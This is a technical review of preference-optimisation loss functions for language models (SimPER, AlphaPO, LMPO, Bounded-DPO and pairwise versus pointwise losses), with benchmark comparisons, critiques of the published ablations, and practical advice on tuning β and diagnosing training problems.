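SimPER gives every pair the same weight, however well or badly the score orders it. The Bradley-Terry loss does nearly the same when β is close to zero. A linear loss has no lower bound when the scores are log-ratios, but it can't fall below −1 when they are mean token probabilities.

A developer could instead put the same score into the Bradley-Terry loss. With β = 1, the example pair's preference probability is σ(0.081) = 0.520. A probability of 0.9 requires β·gap = 2.197, so β would have to be about 27. At that value, a tie has a gradient weight of 13.5, and a gap of 0.5 gives a preference probability of 0.999999. With the linear loss, the developer doesn't have to choose β, but the scores no longer correspond to preference probabilities.

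The difference appears when annotators disagree. If a share q of them prefer the first response, the average loss is −(2q − 1)(p₁ − p₂). For any q above 0.5, this loss is lowest at p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. A 51% majority therefore pushes the policy toward the same extremes as a unanimous vote, but with a gradient one-fiftieth as large.

Xiao and colleagues regard this concentration on a few responses as an advantage. They argue that, without length normalisation, SimPER approximately minimises the total variation distance between the policy and the distribution of chosen responses. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. However, once a missing constant is restored, their proof gives only an upper bound on the distance, and minimising the bound may not minimise the distance. Suppose 60% of the chosen responses to a prompt are A and 40% are B. A policy that matches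 these frequencies has a distance of zero. Ignoring the rejected term, SimPER's loss is lowest for a policy that always produces A, whose distance is 0.4.

### SimPER's results

The main experiments used UltraFeedback prompts and the same four Mistral and Llama settings as SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPER's length-controlled win rate was 22.4% compared with SimPO's 21.5% for Mistral-Base, and 37.8% compared with 32.1% for Mistral-Instruct. The table gives the Llama-3 results, with GSM8K for comparison. Two of the baselines, Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) and Contrastive Preference Optimization, use unbounded log-probabilities and add a supervised loss on the chosen response.

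| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Base | AlpacaEval 2, Instruct | GSM8K, Base | GSM8K, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 40.3% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 44.7% | 31.5% | 50.7% |
| SLiC | 12.3% | 26.9% | 48.8% | 66.6% |
| Contrastive Preference Optimization | 10.8% | 28.9% | 46.9% | 67.4% |
| SimPER | 25.2% | 48.5% | 51.0% | 68.6% |

SimPER and the two methods with a supervised loss largely avoid SimPO's drop in accuracy on school maths, and the Mistral results show the same grouping. Keeping the probability of the chosen response high seems to matter for maths, and a bounded score is only one way to do it. Only SimPER does well on both benchmarks.

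The gains probably don't come from better tuning. Xiao and colleagues searched four learning rates for SimPER, while the ranges they list for SimPO allow 48 combinations of learning rate, β and γ. But their AlpacaEval 2 figures for SimPO on Mistral exactly match those Meng and colleagues published, so SimPER and SimPO may not have run in the same environment.

Their ablation removes length normalisation, which lowers GSM8K accuracy for Llama-3-Base from 51.0% to 44.3%, and separately adds a reference model, which lowers it to 45.2%. Neither change tests the exponential. The first comparison is also hard to interpret. A 300-token response with an average log-probability of −0.8 has a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁴, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If the ablation used whole-response probabilities, most pairs would have had no gradient, and the drop in accuracy would reflect the lack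 of preference training more than the removal of length normalisation.

### AlphaPO

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, replace SimPO's score with

s = (1 − p^(−α)) / α

and keep the rest of its loss, including β and the margin γ. The parameter α sets the shape of the curve. The derivative with respect to p is p^(−α−1), which is positive for every α, so the score always rises with likelihood.

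The score has a maximum of 0, at p = 1, for every α. Its lower limit depends on the sign of α. If α is negative, p^(−α) shrinks to zero as p does, and the score approaches 1/α. If α is positive, p^(−α) grows without limit as p shrinks to zero, so the score has no lower limit.

At α = 0 the formula divides by zero, but its limit is log p, which is SimPO's score. For small α, p^(−α) = e^(−α log p) is approximately 1 − α log p, and substituting this into the formula leaves log p. At α = −1 the score is p − 1, which is SimPER's score minus a constant that cancels in the gap.

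| α | Lowest possible score | Gap on the example pair | Rise in score per unit of log p, at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.5 | 0.033 | 0.0001 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.081 | 0.01 |
| 0 | None | 0.200 | 1 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.250 | 3.2 |
| 1 | None | 0.493 | 100 |

The last column is p^(−α). For positive α, it grows without limit as a response becomes less likely, and the softmax doesn't cancel it. The effect on training depends on which response is unlikely. With α = 0.25, β = 2 and γ = 1, a chosen response at p = 0.01 paired with a rejected one at 0.368 gets an upward push of 6.3, compared with 2.0 for SimPO and 0.01 for SimPER. A rejected response at 0.01 paired with a chosen one at 0.449 gets a downward push of only 0.000003, because the score gap is so large.

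A positive α thus concentrates training on badly misordered pairs, which SimPER's score handles least well. Gupta and colleagues prove more broadly that as α rises, the gradient vanishes for correctly ordered pairs and generally grows without limit for the others. As α falls towards minus infinity, the gradient vanishes for all pairs.

They varied α for three instruction-tuned models trained on UltraFeedback prompts. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at α = 0.25 for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and at α = 0.1 for Gemma-2-9B. The score functions at these peaks have no lower limit. The bounded ones have α below the peak, where the win rate dropped faster than it did above.

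This sweep may have put negative values of α at a disadvantage. In a related study of training dynamics, Gupta and colleagues held the other hyperparameters fixed while varying α from −2 to 2. If they also did this here, using their tuned settings, Llama-3 had β = 2.5 and a margin of 2.5. At α = −1, β times the gap can't exceed 2.5, so even a perfectly separated pair would only just reach the margin. At α = −2, no pair could reach it. A fair test of a bounded score needs a larger β or a smaller margin.

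In the dynamics study, likelihoods fell most for α near zero and much less at −2 and 2, yet values near zero gave the best win rates. This also casts some doubt on the idea that keeping the chosen response's likelihood from falling leads to better text.

The next table compares the tuned versions of SimPO and AlphaPO. A reward model ranked each model's own responses to form the training pairs. The second Llama-3 row and the Gemma-2 row use a different reward model, ArmoRM.

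| Model | Settings changed besides α | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, AlphaPO | ArenaHard, SimPO | ArenaHard, AlphaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Learning rate | 29.7% | 33.0% | 21.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Margin | 42.1% | 45.4% | 32.8% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3-8B (ArmoRM) | Learning rate | 51.7% | 53.0% | 35.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 73.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 57.7% |

Only the Gemma comparison changes α alone, and it has the smallest gain on AlpacaEval 2 and a loss on ArenaHard. An earlier method, f-DPO, used related score shapes with a reference model and no length normalisation. According to Gupta and colleagues, none of these shapes beat α = 0, which is ordinary DPO.

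### LMPO

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, leave SimPO's score as it is and change the margin. Their method, LMPO, has the loss

loss = log( 1 + h e^(−d) )

d = β(log p₁ − log p₂) − λm

The constant h is a home advantage for the rejected response, and log h does the same job as SimPO's γ. The new part is m, which before standardisation is

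m = (1 − p₁)( 1 − (p₁ − p₂)⁵ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are length-adjusted probabilities, computed by multiplying each response's average log-probability by the ratio of the pair's average length to that response's length, then exponentiating. In the example pair, this turns 0.449 and 0.368 into 0.549 and 0.223, so m is 0.4495. Without the fifth-power term, m would be 0.4512. That term has almost no effect unless the two probabilities are far apart, so m stays close to 1 − p₁. The loss therefore falls as the chosen response's probability rises, much as a supervised loss would. When the chosen response is the shorter one, the length adjustment lowers p₁ and so increases the margin.

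The raw margin lies between 0 and 2, but the score is still a length-normalised log-probability with no lower limit. When the chosen response is very unlikely, the margin's gradient shrinks in proportion to p₁, while the main term's gradient stays at full strength. Li and colleagues also standardise m by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over training, so the final range of m depends on the data.

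They compared LMPO with SimPO in the usual four settings, training the Mistral versions of SimPO themselves and using a published model for Llama-3.

| Setting | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, LMPO | ArenaHard, SimPO | ArenaHard, LMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 17.7% | 20.9% | 14.3% | 13.8% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 29.7% | 29.8% | 22.3% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3-Base | 21.6% | 21.3% | 26.9% | 30.1% |
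| Llama-3-Instruct | 43.9% | 43.7% | 33.8% | 34.3% |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled. LMPO's clearest achievement is shorter responses. With Mistral-Base, its responses on that benchmark had an average length of 1,351, compared with 1,803 for SimPO. Its raw win rate was also lower, at 14.9% compared with 16.5%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method does poorly on maths.

Their ablations on Llama-3-Base don't suggest that the ArenaHard gain came from the bounded margin. Without standardisation, the win rate fell from 30.1% to 22.5%, below SimPO's. When they replaced the fifth power with other functions, an unbounded logarithm scored 27.9%, compared with 29.3% for a bounded cubic and 25.2% for a bounded sigmoid. The 95% intervals are about two points either way, so the ranking of the three is uncertain.

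On Mistral-Base, raising λ from 0.05 to 1 increased the length-controlled win rate from 16.1% to 20.9%. It also unexpectedly made the chosen responses' likelihood fall faster, even though Li and colleagues had added the margin partly to prevent that fall.

### Bounding only the rejected response

Cho and colleagues change one term of DPO. In their method, Bounded-DPO, a mixture of the policy and the reference model replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response:

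π_mix = λπ + (1 − λ)π_ref

The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ)π_ref. If the rejected response's ordinary log-ratio score is s, its new score is log(λe^s + 1 − λ), which can't fall below log(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, this floor is about −0.69. The chosen response keeps its ordinary log-ratio score.

Both formulas rise with likelihood. Reducing the rejected response's probability to zero adds only 0.69 to the score gap, so with β = 0.1 and the chosen response at its reference probability, the preference probability can't exceed 0.517. Any further increase requires making the chosen response more likely.

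Cho and colleagues criticize DPO with an example in which halving the chosen response's probability and cutting the rejected one's to nearly zero gives a lower loss than raising the chosen response's probability to 0.9. Bounded-DPO reverses the order, with a loss of 0.693 for the first change and 0.653 for the second.

The rejected response's gradient shrinks by the factor

λe^s / (λe^s + 1 − λ)

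With λ = 0.5, this factor is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 after the response has lost 2 nats and 0.007 after it has lost 5. The chosen response's factor is always 1. The fading depends on how much the response's likelihood has changed from the reference model, whereas SimPER's depends on how likely the response is now. A chosen response that starts out very unlikely therefore still gets full weight, unlike with SimPER. However, the developer has to keep the reference model.

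Cho and colleagues also prove a guarantee for training on a single pair. If the loss never rises above its starting value, the chosen response's probability stays above (1 − λ) times its reference value. This holds because the gap starts at zero and can't become negative, so the chosen response's score is at least the rejected one's, which is at least log(1 − λ). In the example pair, the chosen response's log-probability could never fall below −20.69. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one of them rises, so the guarantee doesn't cover every pair.

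They trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, a set of 541 instructions for which a program can check whether the model complied. For GSM8K, they trained on UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset. DPO-Positive adds a penalty to DPO when the chosen response's probability falls below its probability under the reference model.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
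|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

The differences are small. On the looser prompt-level measure, Bounded-DPO's lead over DPO for the 0.5B model is 11 of the 541 prompts. Each configuration was run once.

In a separate run on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs, DPO lowered the likelihood of both responses. Bounded-DPO raised the likelihood of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one, and stayed close to the reference model. DPO-Positive behaved similarly. Adding a supervised loss moved the policy far from the reference model.

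### Which losses are still Bradley-Terry likelihoods

Under a Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities of the two possible decisions on a pair add up to 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the decision that occurred.

| Method | Range of the score | Range of the loss on a pair | Bradley-Terry likelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPER | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | No |
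| AlphaPO, α < 0 | 1/α to 0 | Limited above and below | Only if γ = 0 |
| AlphaPO, α > 0 | No lower limit | No upper limit | Only if γ = 0 |
| LMPO | No lower limit | No upper limit | No |
| Bounded-DPO | Floor for the rejected response only | Minimum above zero, no upper limit | No |

SimPER's loss isn't the negative logarithm of a probability, because the example pair's loss of −0.081 would then imply a probability of 1.08. AlphaPO fails for the same reason as SimPO, since all its tuned settings have a positive margin. LMPO recalculates its margin for the winner and also handicaps it through h.

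Bounded-DPO has no margin, but it scores a response differently depending on whether it won. For the example pair, with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, it gives the actual decision a probability of 0.584 and the opposite decision 0.442, which add up to 1.026 instead of 1. The difference is small here, but a developer who needs calibrated preference probabilities can't take them directly from this loss.

### Whether bounding explains the gains

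SimPER has the largest gains, but the evidence about what causes them is the weakest. It differs from SimPO in using an exponential, a linear loss and no margin, and no experiment tests these changes separately. The closest is AlphaPO at α = −1, which uses the same score in SimPO's loss. AlphaPO's performance peaked at a higher α, which suggests that SimPER's advantage comes more from the linear loss, or from the combination of changes, than from the score's limited range. A direct test would train on mean token probabilities with a Bradley-Terry loss, no margin and a β tuned for the smaller gaps between scores.

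Differences between baselines are another difficulty. The three papers that compare against SimPO report different length-controlled win rates for it on AlpacaEval 2.

| Paper | SimPO, Mistral-Instruct | New method | SimPO, Llama-3-Instruct | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SimPER* | 32.1% | 37.8% | 44.7% | 48.5% |
| *AlphaPO* | 29.7% | 33.0% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization* | 29.7% | 29.8% | 43.9% | 43.7% |

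When the methods are compared with the highest SimPO figure in each setting, AlphaPO's lead shrinks from 3.3 points to less than one, LMPO falls behind, and SimPER still leads. LMPO's 3.2-point gain on Mistral-Base also disappears against the published SimPO result of 21.5%. In any case, LMPO's score has no lower limit, and neither does AlphaPO's at its best settings, so their results aren't evidence for bounded scores.

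Bounded-DPO has the cleanest test because it is identical to DPO at λ = 1, and Cho and colleagues varied λ with everything else fixed. It beat DPO on IFEval and GSM8K at every other value they tried, with the best overall results at λ = 0.5. Normalisation, the reference model and tuning can't explain the gains. But λ = 0.5 also halves the gradient on the rejected response from the first step, before the floor has any effect. Simply halving that gradient in DPO might work as well, and Cho and colleagues didn't include that control.

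## Comparing scores and testing a choice

The table lists the main scores and their values on the example pair. For any single response, all of them increase with π(y|x). They differ in how they rank different responses and in how much their values can change.

| Score | Ranks responses by | Lower limit | Upper limit | Needs π_ref? | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log π | Total probability | None | 0 | No | −16 | −10 | −6 |
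| Log-ratio (DPO) | Log-probability gained since π_ref | None | −log π_ref | Yes | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Log-ratio divided by length | Log-probability gained per token | None | −log π_ref ÷ length | Yes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Length-normalised log-probability (SimPO) | Mean token probability | None | 0 | No | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Log-odds of mean token probability (ORPO) | Mean token probability | None | None | No | −0.203 | −0.541 | 0.338 |
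| AlphaPO, α = 0.25 | Mean token probability | None | 0 | No | −0.886 | −1.136 | 0.250 |
| Mean token probability (SimPER) | Mean token probability | 0 | 1 | No | 0.449 | 0.368 | 0.081 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | Depends on which response won | −0.69, rejected response only | −log π_ref, slightly lower for the rejected response | Yes | 4 | 0.620 | 3.380 |

SimPO, ORPO, AlphaPO and SimPER all rank responses by mean token probability, so switching between their scores changes the gradients and the spacing between responses but not their order. Only log π ranks the rejected response first.

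The positive gaps range from 0.081 to 3.380. With β = 0.1, the log-ratio score gives this pair a preference probability of 0.574, while the mean token probability gives 0.502. Comparing scores at the same β therefore largely measures differences in their scales.

### Eight methods, tuned separately

Gorbatovski and colleagues avoided this problem by searching over β for each of eight methods. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO have pairwise losses. ASFT, Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), APO-Zero and Cal-DPO have pointwise losses, and the last three use DPO's log-ratio score. NCA treats each response as an example to classify. APO-Zero raises a sigmoid of the chosen score and lowers a sigmoid of the rejected one. Cal-DPO keeps a loss on the gap between the scores, but it counts as pointwise because it adds squared penalties that pull each score towards its own target. The paper's numbers differ between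 versions, and the figures here come from the latest version (2026).

The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model received supervised fine-tuning on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations, then preference training on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The researchers also trained the 3B model to summarise Reddit posts. To test the results without using a model as judge, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 53,000 pairs of maths solutions and checked the final answers on six benchmarks.

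The search covered at least six values of β per method, usually with three or four learning rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods had 7 to 24 combinations each and the pointwise methods had 24 to 36. SimPO had the fewest because it used a single learning rate there.

One of the two changes ORPO and ASFT needed for a fair comparison was a separate fine-tuning stage, followed by training on the preference loss alone. This raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1% and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%. DPO scored 23.4% in the same test. The fine-tuning stage can be short. In a separate experiment, all eight methods reached at least 95% of their full performance after fine-tuning on about a tenth of UltraChat.

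The other change was to multiply the log-odds by β, which is 1 in the original methods. The table compares results at β = 1 with those at the best value found. The β = 1 figures are the final results minus the reported gains.

| Test | ORPO, β = 1 | ORPO, tuned β | ASFT, β = 1 | ASFT, tuned β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2% | 90.2% | 43.8% | 87.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8% | 28.3% | 12.6% | 20.8% |

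ASFT's best β on the summaries was 0.001. When β is that small, ASFT's gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of ORPO's preference loss, so part of ASFT's gain from tuning may come from behaving less like a pointwise method.

The best β also varied widely between settings.

| Method | Summaries, 3B | UltraFeedback, 3B | UltraFeedback, 8B | UltraFeedback, Mistral | Maths, 7B | Maths, 14B |
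|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| SimPO | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| ORPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| ASFT | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

DPO's usual value of 0.1 was best in only one of the six settings. ORPO's best value varied by a factor of 700. SimPO's best value on maths, 20, was the largest tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

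### The loss mattered more than the score

The next table gives the results for the larger models. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled, and the maths column averages accuracy over the six benchmarks.

| Method | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, 8B, best run | AlpacaEval 2, 8B, mean of best three | ArenaHard, 8B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8% | 26.2% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
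| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2% | 27.1% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7% | 27.0% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3% | 25.7% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.8% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8% | 20.3% | 13.5% | 30.8% |

Every pairwise method beat every pointwise method in each column. The best runs of the four pairwise methods on AlpacaEval 2 are within 1.5 points of one another, and each has a standard error of about 0.8. ORPO has the best single run but the lowest mean over its best three runs, so the ranking of the four depends on which of these measures is used.

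The pairwise methods also led throughout on Mistral 7B. On Llama 3.2 3B, though, the two groups were close, averaging 11.0% and 10.5% on AlpacaEval 2. On the summaries, seven methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87%. The maths results at 7B also overlapped.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the grouping by comparing all 70 ways to divide eight methods into two sets of four. On the 8B model, dividing them into pairwise and pointwise methods gave the largest difference on all four measures, the strongest result this test can produce (p = 0.014). On the 3B model, it gave the largest difference on two of the four measures.

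The cleanest evidence comes from putting the same score into both kinds of loss. They did this on the maths task with three scores.

| Score | Pairwise, 7B | Pointwise, 7B | Pairwise, 14B | Pointwise, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7% | 29.0% | 32.8% | 30.8% |
| AlphaPO's score | 29.5% | 29.2% | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| −π_ref/π (a version of f-DPO) | 26.7% | 26.4% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

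The pairwise loss did better in all six comparisons, by up to 2.4 points. The familiar scores perform about equally well, but the table also shows that a badly shaped score can do harm, which limits the claim that the score is secondary. Replacing DPO's log-ratio with −π_ref/π lowered accuracy at 14B from 32.8% to 28.4%, a larger drop than any caused by switching to a pointwise loss. The two scores rank responses identically, since −π_ref/π equals −e^(−log-ratio) and so rises with the log-ratio, but they space the responses differently. Once training has raised a chosen response's log-likelihood by 4 nats, further gains raise its −π_ref/π score at only e⁻⁴, or about 2%, of the starting rate.

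With the pairwise loss, AlphaPO worked best at α = 2 at both sizes, which gives a curve with no lower limit. Gupta and colleagues had found that an α of 0.25 or less worked best on instruction-following, so the shape may need tuning for each task too.

The study doesn't show whether log-odds are themselves better than log-ratios, because switching from DPO to ORPO also removes the reference model and replaces summing over tokens with normalising by length. The normalisation differs because Gorbatovski and colleagues applied it only to methods that originally used it. They also picked learning rates by AlpacaEval 2 results, which makes the best figures somewhat optimistic, though the pointwise methods generally had more settings to choose from and so should have benefited more. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and every method trained on fixed pairs, so the result may not hold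 for larger models or for training on fresh responses.

### Why a pointwise loss might do worse

Gorbatovski and colleagues blame prompt-specific bias, meaning the average score of the responses to a prompt. Responses to a prompt with formulaic answers might all have a high mean token probability, while responses to a request for a poem might all have a low one. This average doesn't affect a pairwise loss, which depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss favors raising the score of a chosen poem above a fixed level and lowering the score of a rejected formulaic answer below it.

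We can measure the incentive by adding up the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two scores. For a pairwise loss they cancel. For ASFT with β = 1 the sum on the example pair is

(0.449 − 1) + 0.368 = −0.183

so the loss would fall if both scores rose together, even though that does nothing for their order.

They hypothesize that this uses up model capacity. Pointwise losses should then do worse only at intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on an easy task and neither loss does well on a very hard one. To test this, they trained tiny neural networks to rank pairs of numbers, with 1,000 repeats per configuration. When they added 0.9 to both scores on half the prompts, the pointwise losses were less accurate with three hidden units, but the difference was unclear with one unit and disappeared with more than four. Without the added bias, all the losses were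 equally accurate.

The mechanism works in this toy problem. Whether it explains the language model results is less clear, because nobody measured each task's difficulty independently. The researchers classed the 8B task as intermediate after seeing that the methods differed on it. Their measurements on trained models partly support the hypothesis. Prompt-specific bias stayed higher under pairwise losses on the 8B model, as the hypothesis predicts, but the 3B results were mixed.

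### Squared and logistic losses

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) held the score fixed and compared two pairwise losses. They used each loss to train a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts. One was the logistic loss, as in DPO, and the other was a squared loss with a finite target, as in IPO. They ran each loss with the log-ratio score and with log π alone.

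Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate for about 2,000 steps. Quality then collapsed under the logistic loss but stayed fairly stable under the squared loss. The log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell sharply under the logistic loss and mildly under the squared loss. By the end, the average gap was about 73 nats for the logistic loss and about 5 for the squared loss. Both figures were nearly the same whether the score was the log-ratio or log π.

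Their theoretical explanation is the curvature of the loss. If a loss has curvature c near its minimum, an excess loss of ε allows an error of roughly √(2ε/c) in the gap. At a gap of 73 with β = 0.1, the logistic loss has curvature of about 0.0000066, so an excess loss of 0.0001 allows an error of 5.5 nats. The squared loss with β = 0.5 has curvature 0.5 everywhere, so the same excess loss allows an error of 0.02 nats.

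Subtracting the reference log-probability gave a small, consistent improvement with the squared loss. With the logistic loss, log π did slightly better early on, and the log-ratio did better only after both policies had collapsed.

Agarwal and colleagues tried only three values of β, and the logistic loss did best at the smallest, 0.1. On the same kind of summaries, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO did best at β = 0.05, where it won 91.2% of comparisons and IPO won 91.4%. The squared loss may therefore protect against training for too long without improving the best result of a well-tuned run.

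### How large a difference has to be

In 2026, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compared 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five random seeds each. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO, which scored 49.76% on average, with a spread of 2.27 points. By its estimate, the choice of loss changes results by about 1 point, the type of training by about 10 and model size by about 50.

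However, the test was strict because it corrected for many comparisons. If 2.27 is the standard deviation across seeds and the variants vary as much, a variant would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass. The study is good evidence against large improvements, but it could easily have missed an improvement of 2 points. Even a single uncorrected comparison with five seeds on each side would need a lead of about 3.3 points. Many published differences between scores are smaller than that and come from one run each.

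### Before training

A developer testing a score should first write down which ordering of responses it must preserve, such as by total probability, probability per token or change from the reference model. Two quick checks of the code are to raise log π for the chosen response by 0.01, which should raise its score and lower the loss, and to swap the labels, which should turn a preference probability of q into 1 − q. Losses with a margin, such as SimPO's, fail the swap check by design.

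The next step is to score held-out pairs with the untrained policy and count how often the chosen response scores higher. With 1,000 pairs, an agreement of 60% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Low agreement shows how much the policy has to change, but it isn't a reason to reject a score function, since training is supposed to raise agreement. DPO's log-ratio is zero for every response at this stage, so the useful quantity for DPO is the gap between the reference model's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses.

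Agreement can be misleading if length drives it. If the chosen response is longer in 60% of pairs, a rule that always picks the longer response agrees with 60% of the labels regardless of content. Reporting agreement separately for pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter helps, as does reporting the rank correlation between score and token count. The correlation doesn't have to be zero, since length can reflect quality.

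One starting point for the β search is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the gaps in the same held-out scores. At that value, a pair ranked correctly by one standard deviation gets a weight of 0.27β, and a pair ranked incorrectly by the same amount gets 0.73β. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the search grid is centered at about 3.3. For the log-ratio, the gaps have to come from a short pilot run. This starting point comes from arithmetic and is not a tested recipe, but *ξ-DPO* (2026) uses a related idea. It replaces SimPO's β and γ, which it describes as difficult to set, with one hyperparameter taken from a quantile of the prior distribution of gaps.

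### During the search

Each score needs its own sweep over β and the learning rate, with a similar number of settings. If the best value lies at the edge of the grid, the grid has to extend past it. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran a dense grid for DPO across several sizes of one model family. The best learning rate changed with model size, and settings didn't transfer between datasets. Intermediate checkpoints gave an early, low-compute signal of which settings were promising, which makes a large sweep more practical.

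Mahadik and colleagues also found that the settings with the lowest validation loss only weakly matched those that did best on benchmarks. One reason is that runs with nearly identical DPO losses can end up at very different distances from the reference model, as Kruzhilov showed on HelpSteer3, where the divergence differed about tenfold. He makes runs easier to compare by recomputing the validation loss with β = 1, whatever value each run trained with. This works only for runs that share a score, because gaps in different scores are in different units. Developers should choose settings by the quality of generated responses to prompts that they won't use for the final comparison.

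The log for each run should include:

- the average log π of chosen and rejected responses, separately, on held-out pairs
- the mean and spread of the raw gaps, before multiplying by β
- the share of pairs in the right order
- the length of the policy's own responses
- the divergence from the reference model.

Averaging log π − log π_ref over new responses sampled from the policy estimates the divergence. Averaging over the training pairs doesn't, because those responses didn't come from the current policy. A method that trains without a reference model still needs a frozen copy of the starting model for this measurement.

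### At equal divergence

A policy can win more often because its settings let it move further from the reference model. Plotting each run's win rate against its divergence from the reference model separates this effect from that of the score. Suppose policies trained with score A win 25% of comparisons at 10 nats and 28% at 20 nats, and a policy trained with score B wins 26.5% at 12 nats. Score A has the highest win rate, but interpolating between its two runs gives 25.6% at 12 nats, so score B does better at the same divergence.

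In Gorbatovski and colleagues' version of this plot for the 8B model, the pairwise methods reached higher win rates than the pointwise ones, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The methods that use log-odds didn't start near zero divergence even at high β, because their losses don't include the reference model. Scores that don't use a reference model may therefore have no low-divergence runs to compare.

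To support a claim about the score, a developer also needs to compare runs that differ only in the score. For instance, to test log-odds against plain logarithms, a developer could use the mean token probability in both runs, leave out the margin and the supervised term, and tune β separately for each. The best-performing scores should be run with several random seeds, since the differences between them are likely to be small.

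### Warning signs

The last column of the table shows which remedies and diagnoses researchers have tested and which follow from the formulas. A remedy that worked in an experiment on one model and dataset may not work on another.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response's score falls when its log π rises | Wrong sign or unsuitable transformation | Correct the formula | Derivation |
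| Scores agree with labels mainly when the chosen response is shorter | Summed log-probability without a reference | Divide by length, or subtract a reference log-probability | Derivation, plus Meng and colleagues' ablation for dividing by length |
| Chosen and rejected responses both become less likely | The two responses are too similar | Remove the most similar pairs | Experiment by Razin and colleagues |
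| The loss barely moves from 0.693 | β·gap is small, perhaps because β is tiny | Check the raw gaps, then raise β or the learning rate | Derivation, and experiments by Kruzhilov |
| The loss levels off well above zero although the order is right | A bounded score with too small a β | Raise β and retune the learning rate | Derivation |
| Gaps keep growing while responses get worse | Logistic loss on one-sided labels | Stop earlier, or use a loss with a finite target | Experiment by Agarwal and colleagues for the finite target |
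| Two runs have the same loss but different win rates | Different β with the same β·gap | Compare raw gaps and divergence | Derivation, and experiments by Kruzhilov |
| The log-odds become infinite | Mean token probability rounds to 1 | Compute 1 − p in higher precision | Derivation |
| The raw win rate rises but the length-controlled one doesn't | The policy writes more | Check response length and the labels' preference for it | Experiment by Dubois and colleagues for the judge's length bias |
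| Responses get shorter but less accurate | Training exploits confidence in place of length | Measure accuracy and confidence on the policy's own responses | Experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in reinforcement learning only |
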